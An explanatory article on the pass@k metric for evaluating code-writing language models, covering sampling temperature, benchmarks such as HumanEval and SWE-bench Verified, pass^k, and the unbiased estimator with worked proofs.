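# The pass@k metric for code generation: how it is estimated, how many samples it needs, and what it shows about code repair

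## How code-writing models are tested

Pass@k measures how well a language model writes computer programs. The model makes k separate attempts at a programming problem, and the problem counts as solved if at least one attempt passes all of its tests when run. The pass@k score is the probability of that outcome, averaged over a collection of problems. Pass@1 allows one attempt and pass@10 allows ten, so under the same settings the score never falls as k grows. Researchers have reported pass@k since 2021, at first for short functions written from scratch and later also for repairs to existing software.

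### Sampling and temperature

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software running the model draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. Each draw affects later ones, so two runs on the same request can produce quite different programs, one right and one wrong. For example, one run may begin a function with a loop and another with a call to a library routine. Each complete program is called a sample, or an attempt.

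The temperature, T, controls how random the draws are. Before drawing, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. Suppose that at T = 1, which leaves the probabilities unchanged, one token has a probability of 0.8 and the only other candidate has 0.2. At T = 0.2 the exponent is 5, and the second token's probability drops to about 0.001. At T = 0.8 it is about 0.15. A program contains dozens or hundreds of such choices, so attempts at a low temperature are nearly alike, while attempts at a higher one vary widely. At T = 0 the software always takes the most likely token, so every run gives the same program. This setting, called greedy decoding, is still common. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026), a study of how the wording of a request affects the code, uses it throughout, with one program per problem. A study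 that works this way can report only pass@1, because further attempts would be copies of the first.

The best temperature depends on k. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, introduced Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI, and looked for the temperature that gave the highest score at each k. For a version with 679 million parameters, it was 0.2 with one attempt and 0.8 with a hundred. A low temperature keeps a single attempt close to the most likely program, but when only one of a hundred attempts has to succeed, the variety from a higher temperature improves the odds. A pass@k figure thus describes a model at a particular temperature, and two figures for the same model can differ simply because they were measured at different temperatures.

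### Tests and benchmarks

A unit test runs a piece of code on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected answer. For example, a test of a sorting program might give it the input 3, 2, 4, 1, 5 and check that it prints 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. A correct program passes this test, but so does one that ignores its input and always prints 1, 2, 3, 4, 5.

This is one reason to keep some tests hidden. The sorting example comes from *SPoC* (Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues, 2019), which gave each problem public and hidden tests. The system could run candidate programs against the public tests as it worked, but the hidden tests were used only to judge its final program. One hidden test for the sorting problem supplies eight numbers, including two 2s, so the program that always prints 1 to 5 fails it.

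"Hidden" tests are usually just left out of the model's prompt. They may still be publicly available, and a model's training data may include them, which is a separate problem that is hard to fix.

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with tests, used to compare models on the same work. HumanEval, which Chen and colleagues released alongside Codex, made pass@k familiar. It has 164 Python problems, with an average of 7.7 tests each. For each problem, the model receives the first line of a function, which gives its name and inputs, and a docstring, a short description that often includes an example or two. The model must write the rest of the function. OpenAI's researchers wrote the problems by hand because Codex had trained on a large fraction of GitHub, the main public store of source code, which already held solutions to many existing exercises. They ran the model's programs in a sandbox,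 an isolated environment that prevents harmful programs from reaching the host computer or the network.

A benchmark score is an average over problems that vary widely in difficulty. Chen and colleagues show three problems, with the probability that a single attempt by the 12-billion-parameter Codex would pass each one. The probability is 0.9 for writing a function that adds 1 to every number in a list, and 0.17 for one that sums the odd numbers at even positions in a list. In the third problem, the model is given a function that scrambles a text by rotating each group of three characters, and must write the function that undoes it. The probability is 0.005, or one attempt in 200.

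### From pseudocode to Codex

Scoring a system by what it manages within a fixed number of tries came from a narrower task than HumanEval's. Kulal and colleagues at Stanford wanted to turn pseudocode, a line-by-line description of a program in plain English, into working C++. They collected 18,356 programs from a programming-contest site and paid crowdworkers to describe each line. Their translation model then proposed up to 100 versions of every line, and a search procedure assembled these into whole programs, compiled them and ran them on the public tests. They measured "success rate at B", the share of cases in which the system produced an accepted program within B trials. Taking the most likely translation of every line succeeded about 25% of the time, compared with 44.7% when the system had 100 trials. *Semantic Scaffolds for Pseudocode-to-Code Generation* (2020), which used the same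 data, restated the measure as the fraction of problems solved with B attempts each, which is close to the later wording of pass@k.

Chen and colleagues adopted the idea in 2021 under the name pass@k and credited it to Kulal and colleagues, but their version differed in two ways. In the earlier pseudocode work, attempts depended on one another. When a program failed to compile, the search used the error message to avoid the line that seemed to be at fault. Codex's attempts were independent samples, so none could benefit from another's failure. The Stanford system also had to choose one final program before running the hidden tests. Under pass@k, all k attempts are run on the hidden tests and one success is enough, so the same tests both select the program and evaluate it.

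Measured this way, the 12-billion-parameter Codex solved 28.8% of HumanEval with one attempt per problem. GPT-3, the general-purpose model from which OpenAI had developed it, solved none, and GPT-J, an openly available model of the time, solved 11.4%. With 100 attempts per problem, Codex solved 70.2% (72.3% in the paper's detailed results). Chen and colleagues called repeated sampling "surprisingly effective" and defended counting the best of many attempts by comparing it with real programming, in which people try an approach, fix bugs and try again. The comparison is loose because the model's attempts are independent, so later ones don't build on earlier failures as a programmer's do.

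*Vibe Coding* (Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues, 2026) reports that frontier models score 95% or more on HumanEval, which is too near the ceiling to tell them apart. Attention has moved to benchmarks in which a model must change real software, but scores on these can also approach the ceiling. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) reports that the leading system had reached 97% by September 2026 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from Python projects. The best model scored 45.5% on the newer and harder FrontierCode 2.0 (Cognition, 2026). Open-source maintainers built that benchmark, and its criteria go beyond passing tests.

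Repeated sampling still raises smaller models' scores substantially. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) reports that one such model scores 45.2% on HumanEval with one attempt and 92.0% with eight. A user who asks this model for a single function, with no tests to identify correct answers, gets a wrong one more often than not, although the 92.0% figure alone would make the model look close to the frontier.

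### Repair

HumanEval tests models on writing new code, but much of the work on real software is changing existing code. *A Survey on Large Language Models for Code Generation* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) accordingly lists code repair as a separate task. Code repair starts from faulty code, while code generation starts from a description in words. A bug is a fault that makes a program behave in a way its developers did not intend, and a patch is a code change meant to remove it.

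A small bug in Django, a widely used Python framework for building websites, is an example of a SWE-bench Verified problem. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reproduces the patch. Django checks each new username against a pattern that allows letters, digits and a few symbols. The pattern ended in `$`, which in Python matches at the end of the text but also just before a final line break. A username ending in an invisible line break therefore got through. The patch replaces `$` with `\Z`, which matches only at the very end. It makes this change in two places because Django has one validator for ASCII usernames and another for usernames in any script.

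Two kinds of tests check whether the patch works. A reproducing test submits "alice" followed by a line break and checks that Django refuses it. This test fails on the old code, which accepts the name, and should pass after the fix. Regression tests check that behaviour that was already correct stays correct. Django must still accept plain "alice" and refuse "alice!". These tests catch a patch that fixes the bug but breaks something else, for example by refusing every username. SWE-bench uses both kinds. The model receives the text of the bug report and the code from before the fix, but not the tests, and it solves the problem only if every test passes with its patch applied.

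Some bugs are vulnerabilities, meaning that an attacker can exploit them, for instance to read private data or take over an account. The username bug would be a vulnerability if a site displayed names without their line breaks, because an attacker could register "admin" plus a line break and appear as the administrator. An input that triggers a vulnerability, such as that username, is called a proof of concept (PoC). After the bug is patched, a tester replays the PoC to see whether the attack still works.

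Repair also changes how much work an attempt takes. Ten or twenty independent tries at a short function take little compute, as *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) points out, but a model repairing a real project may have to read many files, edit several and run the project's tests. The scoring rule can stay the same, with a problem counted as solved if any of k patches passes.

Suppose a model makes ten attempts at the Django bug, and only the tenth passes any of the tests that the others fail. It changes `$` to `\Z` in the ASCII validator but not in the other one. If the reproducing test tries only the ASCII validator, the patch passes both that test and the regression tests, and the bug counts as fixed under pass@10. The patch is plausible but incorrect, because usernames checked by the other validator can still end in a line break. A model can also pass from memory. OpenAI found that Gemini 3 Flash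 Preview, a Google model, could reproduce the new pattern and the exact line numbers of the change given only the problem's identifier. Such recall was one of OpenAI's reasons for abandoning the benchmark in February 2026.

In the ten-attempt case, the score is accurate by definition because one of the ten patches passed every test. This leaves open what, if anything, the score implies about the model or the patch.

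## What pass@k measures

Suppose a single attempt at a problem passes all of its tests with probability p, and so fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, so that the result of one has no bearing on the others, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k. Otherwise at least one passes. For one problem, then:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A benchmark's pass@k is the average of this quantity over its problems. Chen and colleagues published Codex's p for three HumanEval problems, and the formula gives the following scores for them.

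| Problem | pass@1 (p) | pass@10 | pass@100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Add 1 to every number in a list | 90% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| Sum the odd numbers at even positions | 17% | 84.5% | over 99.9% |
| Undo a scrambling of the text | 0.5% | 4.9% | 39.4% |
| Average of the three | 35.8% | 63.1% | 79.8% |

A single attempt at the middle problem is unlikely to succeed, but at least one of ten attempts probably will. On the hardest problem, even a hundred attempts will probably all fail.

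### Why pass@1 does not determine pass@k

The formula applies to each problem separately, and the results are then averaged across the benchmark. Putting the benchmark's average pass@1 into the formula instead usually gives a score that is far too high.

On a benchmark of two problems, one model might always solve the first and never the second, so its p values are 1 and 0, while another solves each problem half the time. Both have a pass@1 of 50%. With ten attempts per problem, the first model still scores 50%, because more attempts don't help on a problem it never solves, while the second scores 99.9%.

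In general, a pass@1 of m is compatible with any pass@k from m itself, when the model solves each problem always or never, up to 1 − (1 − m)^k, when every problem is equally hard for it. The more p varies between problems, the lower the score within that range. The reason is that the curve of pass@k against p flattens out. At k = 10, raising p from 0.5 to 1 gains a tenth of a percentage point, whereas lowering it from 0.5 to 0 loses nearly everything. (This is a case of Jensen's inequality, a general result about averages of curved functions.)

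The effect is large in practice. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran several coding agents ten times on each of the 500 bugs in SWE-bench Verified. An agent here is a model plus the software that lets it read files, run commands and edit code over many steps. The last column of the table below shows what the formula would give if every bug had the average p.

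| Model | pass@1 | pass@5 | pass@5 if all bugs were equally hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSWE-preview | 34.4% | 52.9% | 87.9% |
| Devstral-2 | 63.5% | 76.2% | 99.4% |

Four extra attempts raise DeepSWE-preview's score by about 18 points, while the naive calculation gives more than 50. The gain is smaller because the model fails nearly every time on many of the bugs it fails to fix once.

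On any one problem, each extra attempt multiplies the chance that every attempt fails by 1 − p, so the failure rate falls exponentially with k. Averaged over a benchmark, it often falls much more slowly, as a power of k. If the values of p are spread evenly between 0 and 1, for example, the average failure rate after k attempts is 1/(k + 1), and halving it takes roughly twice as many attempts. If every p were 0.5, one extra attempt would halve it. The average falls slowly because the problems still unsolved at large k are the hardest ones. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) proved that, under mild conditions, the average failure rate follows a power law at large k if and only if the distribution of p follows one near zero. They found the power law in the Pythia models' results on 128 maths problems. They also explained an exception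 in another dataset, of attempts to get models to comply with harmful requests. One small Llama model complied with every request within the allowed number of attempts, so there were no very hard requests to slow the decline.

### Rankings can reverse

A model with a higher pass@1 than another can have a lower pass@k, because the two metrics depend differently on the spread of p. For example, if one model has p values of 0.9 and 0 on a two-problem benchmark and another has 0.3 on both, the first scores higher at k = 1, 45% to 30%, but lower at k = 2, 49.5% to 51%. At k = 10, the scores are 50% and 97%.

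The original Codex results contain small reversals of this kind. Tabnine, a code-completion product, scored higher than the smallest Codex model at one attempt (2.6% to 2.0%) but lower at a hundred (7.6% to 8.6%). On 164 problems, those gaps amount to one or two problems each, so I would not read anything into them. Stronger evidence comes from a dispute about training.

That dispute concerns reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model makes many attempts at a task, an automatic check marks each one, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after such training. The trained models scored higher at small k, but the untrained "base" models overtook them at large k, in both maths and code. On one maths benchmark,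 a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128. Yue and colleagues treated pass@k at large k as the limit of what a model can do, and concluded that the training makes models better at finding solutions they could already reach, without adding new ones.

*AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) reports the opposite for its own 7- and 14-billion-parameter models. On LiveCodeBench, a set of contest problems, they had a higher pass@k than the models they were trained from, from k = 8 to k = 64.

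Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, then asked which of these crossings could be due to chance. Neighbouring points on a pass@k curve reuse the same attempts, so a visible crossing is weaker evidence than it looks. Yang required the trained model to be significantly ahead at some k and significantly behind at a larger one. Yang tested nine publicly available trained models, including four that Yue and colleagues had relied on, under commonly used limits on response length. One narrowly met the standard, but not after a correction for the number of comparisons.

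The length limit strongly affects these comparisons, because an answer that runs out of room counts as a failure. On the same 1,000 maths problems, one trained model never fell behind its base at a limit of 8,000 tokens, fell behind by a statistically unsupported amount at 16,000, and clearly fell behind at 32,000. The base model wrote longer answers, and the lowest limit cut off 31% of them, compared with 12% of the trained model's. On extended versions of HumanEval and MBPP, another set of short Python problems, two trained models scored higher than their base at k = 1 with a limit of 8,000 tokens, and the base did not overtake them by a statistically supported margin as k grew. With a limit of 2,000 tokens, they scored below the base at every k up to 64.

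Some reversals remained at the 32,000-token limit. On 1,060 new competition problems, two 1.5-billion-parameter models fell behind their base model somewhere between about 11 and 63 attempts. For two 7-billion-parameter models, including AceReason-Nemotron, the results did not support a loss.

Two problems from the AIME, an American maths competition, show how such a loss happens. The base model solved each of them in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, one of the small models solved the first in 105 of 128 attempts and the second in none. Its average on the pair rose from 11% to 41%, while its pass@128 fell from almost 100% to about 50%. Yang traced the whole loss at large k to the 2–3% of problems that, like the second one, the trained model no longer solved. On these it kept giving the same wrong answer. Hard problems became easier on average, which fits badly with the idea that training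 only sharpens what the base model could already do, but Yue and colleagues are still right that some solutions are lost.

### Independent attempts, a fixed p and a yes-or-no verdict

The formula rests on assumptions that an evaluation can break.

Independence is the most delicate assumption. At temperature 0, every run in principle produces the same program, so k attempts are no better than one. The formula still holds, because p is either 0 or 1 for each problem and pass@k equals pass@1. Retries therefore don't help, even if the average pass@1 across problems is, say, 50%. Near-copies also occur at temperatures above zero. Nichols, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Write Parallel Code?*, drew 20 programs per problem at a temperature of 0.2 and found that GPT-4 and the largest CodeLlama model often wrote the same program in most or all of the samples, including when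 it was wrong.

Attempts can also share a condition unrelated to the model. For example, a test server might be down on half of all days. If an attempt passes with probability 0.8 when the server is up and can't pass when it is down, p is 0.4 overall. The formula gives a pass@5 of 92%, but if all five attempts take place on the same day, the true figure is about 50%. A shared condition like this raises the probability that all k attempts succeed above p^k, so *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) treats a large excess as a reason to inspect the set-up before assuming the attempts are independent.

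An attempt may also change the conditions for the next one, for instance by leaving a half-finished patch in the project's files. For this reason, *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) restricts the usual estimates to attempts that leave the outside world unchanged, which in practice means resetting the project each time. Letting a model see why its last patch failed deliberately makes its attempts dependent, so it is a different kind of evaluation.

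Temperature also changes p, so the best temperature depends on k. Codex-S, a version of Codex that Chen and colleagues trained further on correct standalone functions, did best at a temperature of 0 with one attempt and 1 with a hundred. They suggest that the extra training narrowed the range of programs it wrote, so it needed more randomness to produce variety. A low temperature tends to push each problem's p towards 0 or 1, because the attempts converge on the same program. Raising the temperature can therefore produce the same kind of reversal as switching models.

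Many researchers now measure pass@1 at a temperature of 0.2 and pass@k for larger k at 0.8, as Nichols and colleagues did. This is reasonable if the aim is to show each score near its best, but the two figures in one row of a results table then come from different distributions of programs, and nobody can get both from a single setting.

The old advice about temperature may not apply to agents. Using their own minimal agent program, Bjarnason and colleagues measured a pass@1 of 31.4% for DeepSWE-preview at temperature 1 and 20.4% at temperature 0. Temperature made no significant difference for Devstral-2. Results also varied between runs at temperature 0, where ten evaluations of DeepSWE-preview with identical settings ranged from 18.2% to 21.4%. Rounding in parallel arithmetic and the way servers group requests can change which of two almost equally likely tokens is chosen, and in an agent's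 long run one changed token can lead to a different strategy.

The computing resources available to an agent also affect its score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports a gap of 6 percentage points on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of agentic coding, between the set-ups with the most and the least resources. Some evaluators also count system failures against the model. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), which covers 507 business tasks with 20 attempts at each, counts any attempt that ends in an API error as a failure.

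The last assumption is that every attempt either passes or fails, but evaluators partly choose what counts as a pass. On APPS, a large set of programming-contest problems, Chen and colleagues stopped any program that ran longer than three seconds. With a thousand attempts per problem, Codex solved 25.0% of the introductory problems, or 27.8% if programs that failed only because they timed out count as correct.

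For some tasks, knowing whether a program passes is not enough. Parallel code, which divides work among many processors, is written to be fast, so Nichols and colleagues scored each program by its speed relative to a good sequential one. Their metric, speedup@k, is the expected best score among k attempts. Pass@k is the special case in which every attempt scores 0 or 1, since the best of k such scores is 1 whenever any attempt passes.

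### Who picks the winner

Scoring the best of k attempts assumes that someone can identify it. Chen and colleagues describe an oracle that picks it, knowing the unit tests in advance. Someone using a code-completion tool usually has no tests and wants one suggestion rather than a hundred.

"Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code" reports that Codex-S solved 37.7% of HumanEval with a single attempt per problem, and 77.5% when it made 100 attempts and the tests selected a correct program if there was one. Keeping the program whose tokens had the highest average log-probability, which requires no tests, solved 44.5%. So a user without tests could gain about 7 of the 40 percentage points that repeated sampling seemed to offer. Choosing by the sum of the log-probabilities instead sometimes did worse than picking at random, probably because each extra token lowers the sum, which favours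 short programs.

Filtering programs with a few tests can achieve most of the oracle's improvement. Each APPS problem comes with three worked examples that the solver can see. Chen and colleagues had Codex write 1,000 programs per problem and discarded those that failed the examples. Choosing one of the remaining programs for each problem solved 22.8% of the introductory problems, compared with 4.1% for one unfiltered program and 25.0% for the oracle. On interview-level problems, the same filter raised the score from 0.14% to 2.64%, compared with 3.70% for the oracle.

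How useful pass@k is to a developer therefore depends on what the developer can check. A developer with a good test that reproduces the bug can filter samples much as the APPS filter does. Without such a test, pass@1 is more relevant, and Nichols and colleagues call it the most useful number for end users. This is consistent with Yue and colleagues' use of pass@k, since they chose it to find out what a model can solve and explicitly not to measure practical usefulness.

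### Measures that look similar

Pass@k counts a program as correct only if it passes every test. If five attempts at a problem each fail a different one of its ten tests, they average 90% of tests passed but score zero on pass@5. The APPS paper reported both the share of tests passed and a strict measure that required passing them all. It included the share of tests passed because so few programs passed every test that the strict results were noisy. Chen and colleagues used only the strict measure.

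Pass@5 scores five unranked attempts, unlike a search engine's top five results, though researchers sometimes treat the two alike. In *Structured Chain-of-Thought Prompting for Code Generation*, Li, Li and colleagues (2023) chose k values of 1, 3 and 5, reasoning that developers mainly use the top five outputs. They drew 20 programs per problem, and their pass@5 score is the average over every possible set of five from those 20. A tool that ranked the 20 sensibly and showed the best five would score higher, and one that ranked them badly would score lower.

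Majority voting does choose a single answer. It groups the attempts that agree, for example programs that give the same outputs on the same inputs, and returns a member of the largest group. Its success depends on how the wrong attempts are distributed, which doesn't affect pass@k. Suppose p is 0.3, so pass@10 is 97%. If the other 70% of attempts all make the same mistake, voting over many attempts almost always returns that mistake, but if they are spread across dozens of different mistakes, it almost always returns a correct program.

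### Pass^k

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k, read "pass hat k", which is the probability that all k attempts succeed, whereas pass@k requires at least one success. For one problem it is p^k, where p is the probability that a single attempt succeeds, and a benchmark's score is again the average over problems. With p = 0.7 and k = 5, pass@k is 99.8% and pass^k is 17%.

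Yao and colleagues' benchmark has an agent act as a customer-service worker for a shop or an airline. A second language model plays the customer, and the agent looks up and changes orders or bookings under written rules. An attempt succeeds if the database ends up in the one correct state and the customer has received the necessary information. Yao and colleagues argued that pass@k suits tasks such as code generation, where tests can verify a solution and more attempts mean more chances to find one. In customer service, a customer who receives the wrong refund isn't helped by other attempts that would have succeeded.

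The estimate of pass^k from n recorded attempts, of which c passed, is C(c, k)/C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. This is the share of all groups of k attempts that contain only successes. GPT-4o completed about 61% of the shop tasks on a single attempt and about 25% on all eight attempts. If every task had been equally hard, the second figure would have been 0.61^8, or about 2%. Variation in difficulty between tasks, which lowers pass@k, raises pass^k, because the tasks that the agent almost always completes keep the average up.

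Researchers have since used pass^k well beyond customer service. *AssetOpsBench* (2025), a benchmark for agents that help maintain industrial equipment, adopts it because industrial operators need consistent behaviour and can't practically rerun an agent until it succeeds. However, its default figure is pass^1, which is the same as pass@1 and doesn't measure consistency. *AgentWorld* (2026) gives the example of an agent that succeeds in eight out of ten trials, with an estimated pass@8 of 100% and pass^8 of 2.2%. It describes the pass^8 figure as the chance that eight users in a row are well served, but ten trials are too few to support that interpretation. An agent whose true p is 0.8 would serve eight in a row 17% of the time, and one more success in the ten trials would have raised the estimate from 2.2% to 20%.

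Bjarnason and colleagues reported both pass@5 and pass^5 for bug repair. DeepSWE-preview's five attempts at a bug all succeeded 15.5% of the time (its pass^5) and all failed 47.1% of the time (1 − pass@5). In the remaining 37.4%, some attempts succeeded and others failed, so the result of a single attempt depended on luck. Devstral-2's pass^5 was 49.1%, and its attempts had mixed results 27.1% of the time. A reliability study from Princeton found that agents' consistency has improved little, even though their safety and their ability to judge their own confidence have improved noticeably.

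Pass@k is the right metric when attempts take few resources, failed attempts do no harm, and a reliable check can identify a successful one. Pass^k is more informative when an agent acts directly on the world and its operator needs to know whether it will succeed repeatedly. Pass@1 is still needed to measure the share of customers served or bugs fixed when each gets one attempt.

Together with pass@1, pass^k shows whether a model fails on the same problems every time. Of the two models with a pass@1 of 50%, the one with p values of 1 and 0 has a pass^10 of 50%, and the one with p values of 0.5 and 0.5 has a pass^10 of 0.1%. A maintenance team could use the first model safely once the team had learned which kind of bug it fails on. The second would be unpredictable on every bug, but with a reliable test and ten attempts per bug it would fix nearly all of them.

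## The unbiased estimator

A model's true p for a problem is unknown, so an evaluator has to estimate pass@k from a limited number of attempts. The direct method, which follows the definition, is to draw k attempts at each problem, run the tests, and record 1 if any attempt passes and 0 if none does. The average over the benchmark is the share of problems solved.

The direct check is right on average but noisy. For the Codex problem with p = 0.17, the true pass@10 is 84.5%, but a single check gives either 0% or 100%, with a standard deviation of 36 percentage points. On a benchmark of 164 problems of this difficulty, the standard deviation of the average score is 2.8 points. The check also wastes information because it scores ten attempts with one pass the same as ten with nine.

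Chen and colleagues replaced it with a procedure that draws n attempts at each problem, where n is at least k, and counts the number c that pass. The estimate for the problem is then:

estimated pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The benchmark's score is the average of these estimates over its problems. Chen and colleagues used n = 200 and values of k up to 100, so the same 200 attempts at each problem were used to estimate pass@1, pass@10 and pass@100.

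### Counting groups of attempts

C(n, k) is the number of possible groups of k among the n attempts, and C(n − c, k) is the number of those groups that contain only failures. The estimate is therefore the share of groups that contain at least one pass. Suppose a model makes four attempts, A, B, C and D, and only B passes. Of the six possible pairs (AB, AC, AD, BC, BD and CD), three contain B, so the estimate of pass@2 is 0.5.

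With k = 1, each group is a single attempt and the estimate is c/n, the plain pass rate. With n = k, there is only one group, so the estimate is 1 if any attempt passed and 0 otherwise. This is the same as the direct check, which is therefore the noisiest version of the estimator.

Extra attempts reduce the noise, and using every possible group of ten reduces it further. With 200 attempts at the p = 0.17 problem, an evaluator could run the direct check on 20 separate groups of ten and average the results. That average has a standard deviation of 8.1 points. The formula averages over all of the groups, about 2 × 10^16 of them, and has a standard deviation of 5.1 points.

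### Why it is unbiased

An estimator is unbiased if its average over many repetitions of the experiment equals the true value. The proof starts with one fixed group of k attempts, say the first k. Each attempt fails with probability 1 − p, independently of the others, so all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k. If the evaluator records 1 when the group contains a pass and 0 otherwise, the average over repetitions is 1 − (1 − p)^k, which is the true pass@k.

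The same is true of every other group of k, because nothing distinguishes the first k attempts from the rest. The estimate is the average of all these records, so it has the same expected value as each of them. The groups overlap, so their records are not independent, but this affects only the variance, because expected values add up regardless of dependence. Walder and Karkhanis (2025) prove the result this way in *Pass@K Policy Optimization*.

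Chen and colleagues had proved it by algebra. The number of passes follows a binomial distribution, so the average share of all-failure groups is a sum over every possible number of passes i, with each term weighted by its probability. Since C(n − i, k) × C(n, i) / C(n, k) equals C(n − k, i), the sum simplifies to:

(1 − p)^k × Σ C(n − k, i) p^i (1 − p)^(n − k − i)

The terms under the summation sign are the probabilities of 0, 1, 2 and so on passes in n − k attempts, so they add up to 1, and only (1 − p)^k remains.

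Both proofs assume that the attempts are independent. *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) introduced PlanSearch, in which a model works out varied plans in plain language before writing code. All the attempts come from one run of the search, so they are not independent, and the paper acknowledges that this may slightly bias the estimator. The formula still gives the exact share of groups of k stored attempts that contain a pass. *Which Answers Agree?* (Gui, Chen and Shen, 2026) draws the same distinction for majority voting. An average over all groups from a stored pool describes that pool without any assumptions, but it is an unbiased estimate for fresh attempts only if the stored ones were independent draws from the same distribution.

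The proofs also assume that the evaluator fixes n in advance. Suppose p is 0.5 and the evaluator stops at the first pass or after three failures. The pass rate c/n is 1 half the time, 1/2 a quarter of the time, 1/3 an eighth of the time, and otherwise 0. Its average is 0.667, above the true 0.5. Stopping early can save money, but it makes the formula biased.

### Other scores for a group

The argument about groups also applies to other metrics. Gui and colleagues note that the scoring rule only has to be fixed in advance, bounded, and independent of the order of the k attempts. For example, requiring every attempt in the group to pass gives the pass^k estimate from the previous section.

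*Are Your LLMs Capable of Stable Reasoning?* (2024) covers the cases in between with G-Pass@k, the probability that at least a chosen fraction of k attempts are correct. If three of ten attempts pass, 21 of the 252 possible groups of five contain all three passes, so the estimated probability of at least three passes in five attempts is 8.3%. When the fraction is small enough that one pass suffices, the formula reduces to the one for pass@k. In the paper's simulation with p = 0.4, the average estimate doesn't change as n grows.

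Walder and Karkhanis extend the estimator to numerical scores, such as the speed of a parallel program. For example, four attempts might run 1, 2, 4 and 8 times as fast as the sequential program. The best score is 2 in one of the six pairs, 4 in two and 8 in three, so the estimated expected best score of two attempts is (2 + 8 + 24)/6, or about 5.7.

### Why the plug-in estimate runs low

Instead of counting, one can put the observed pass rate c/n into the formula from the previous section, which gives the plug-in estimate 1 − (1 − c/n)^k. Although c/n is an unbiased estimate of p, the plug-in estimate of pass@k is too low on average whenever k is more than 1 and p is neither 0 nor 1.

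A case with two attempts can be checked by hand. Let n = k = 2 and p = 0.5, so the true pass@2 is 0.75. Both attempts fail a quarter of the time, exactly one passes half the time, and both pass a quarter of the time. The corresponding plug-in estimates are 0, 0.75 and 1, which average 0.375 + 0.25 = 0.625. The unbiased estimates are 0, 1 and 1, which average 0.75.

Jensen's inequality is again the cause, but the spread now comes from chance in the number of samples that pass, rather than from differences between problems. Because (1 − x)^k is convex (its curve bends upwards), the plug-in estimate on average overstates the probability that every attempt fails, and so understates pass@k.

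Chen and colleagues also describe the plug-in estimate as the probability of finding at least one pass when drawing k attempts from the n with replacement, so the same failed attempt can be drawn more than once. In an example from leehanchung's *Statistics for AI/ML, Part 4*, three of ten attempts pass and k is 5. Without replacement, the probability of drawing five failures is 7/10 × 6/9 × 5/8 × 4/7 × 3/6, or 0.083, so the unbiased estimate is 0.917. With replacement, every factor is 7/10, so the plug-in estimate is 0.832. Because each later factor is smaller without replacement, the unbiased estimate is never below the plug-in estimate from the same data.

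If p is 0.3, the true pass@5 is 0.832, so the plug-in estimate is exactly right in this example and the unbiased estimate is 8.5 points too high. This doesn't make the plug-in estimate better in general, because three passes is only one possible result of ten attempts, and the evaluator can't know that it is the typical one.

| Passes in 10 attempts | Probability if p = 0.3 | Plug-in pass@5 | Unbiased pass@5 |
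| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2.8% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 12.1% | 0.410 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 23.3% | 0.672 | 0.778 |
| 3 | 26.7% | 0.832 | 0.917 |
| 4 | 20.0% | 0.922 | 0.976 |
| 5 | 10.3% | 0.969 | 0.996 |
| 6 or more | 4.7% | 0.990 or more | 1 |
| Average | | 0.760 | 0.832 |

With one or two passes, both estimates fall well short of 0.832. With four or more, neither can exceed 1, so the overestimates can't offset the underestimates unless the estimate for a typical result is also too high. The unbiased formula sets the estimates so that the errors average to zero for any p.

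The plug-in estimate's bias shrinks as n grows, so a model's score depends on how many attempts the evaluator drew. With p = 0.3 and k = 5, the estimate averages 68.9% for n = 5, 76.0% for n = 10, 80.3% for n = 25 and 82.5% for n = 100. Two laboratories testing the same model on the same problem, one with 10 attempts and the other with 100, would report scores 6.5 points apart on average. Chen and colleagues warned that results "can seem better with more samples" for this reason, and that the gap between the estimate and the true value doesn't fully close even when n is more than five times k.

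Their appendix also notes that the unbiased estimate may have slightly higher variance than the plug-in estimate when n is small. In the two-attempt case, its standard deviation is 43 points, compared with 37.5 for the plug-in estimate. The plug-in estimate also has a lower average squared error there, because its lower variance outweighs its bias. With n = 10, k = 5 and p = 0.3, the unbiased estimate has the lower standard deviation, at 20.9 points compared with 21.6.

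Averaging over the many problems in a benchmark reduces random error but not bias. Over 164 problems like the two-attempt one, the root-mean-square error is 3.4 points for the unbiased estimate and 12.8 points for the plug-in estimate, whose error is nearly all bias. This is the main reason to prefer the unbiased formula even when it is a little noisier on each problem.

### Why k cannot exceed n

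The formula requires n to be at least k, and so does every unbiased estimator of pass@k. Suppose an evaluator has one attempt at a problem and wants to estimate pass@2. Any estimator must assign some number a to a failure and some number b to a pass, so its average is a(1 − p) + bp, where p is the probability that an attempt passes. This is linear in p, but the true pass@2 is 2p − p², which is quadratic, so the two can be equal for at most two values of p. An unbiased estimator must match pass@2 at every value, since p is unknown.

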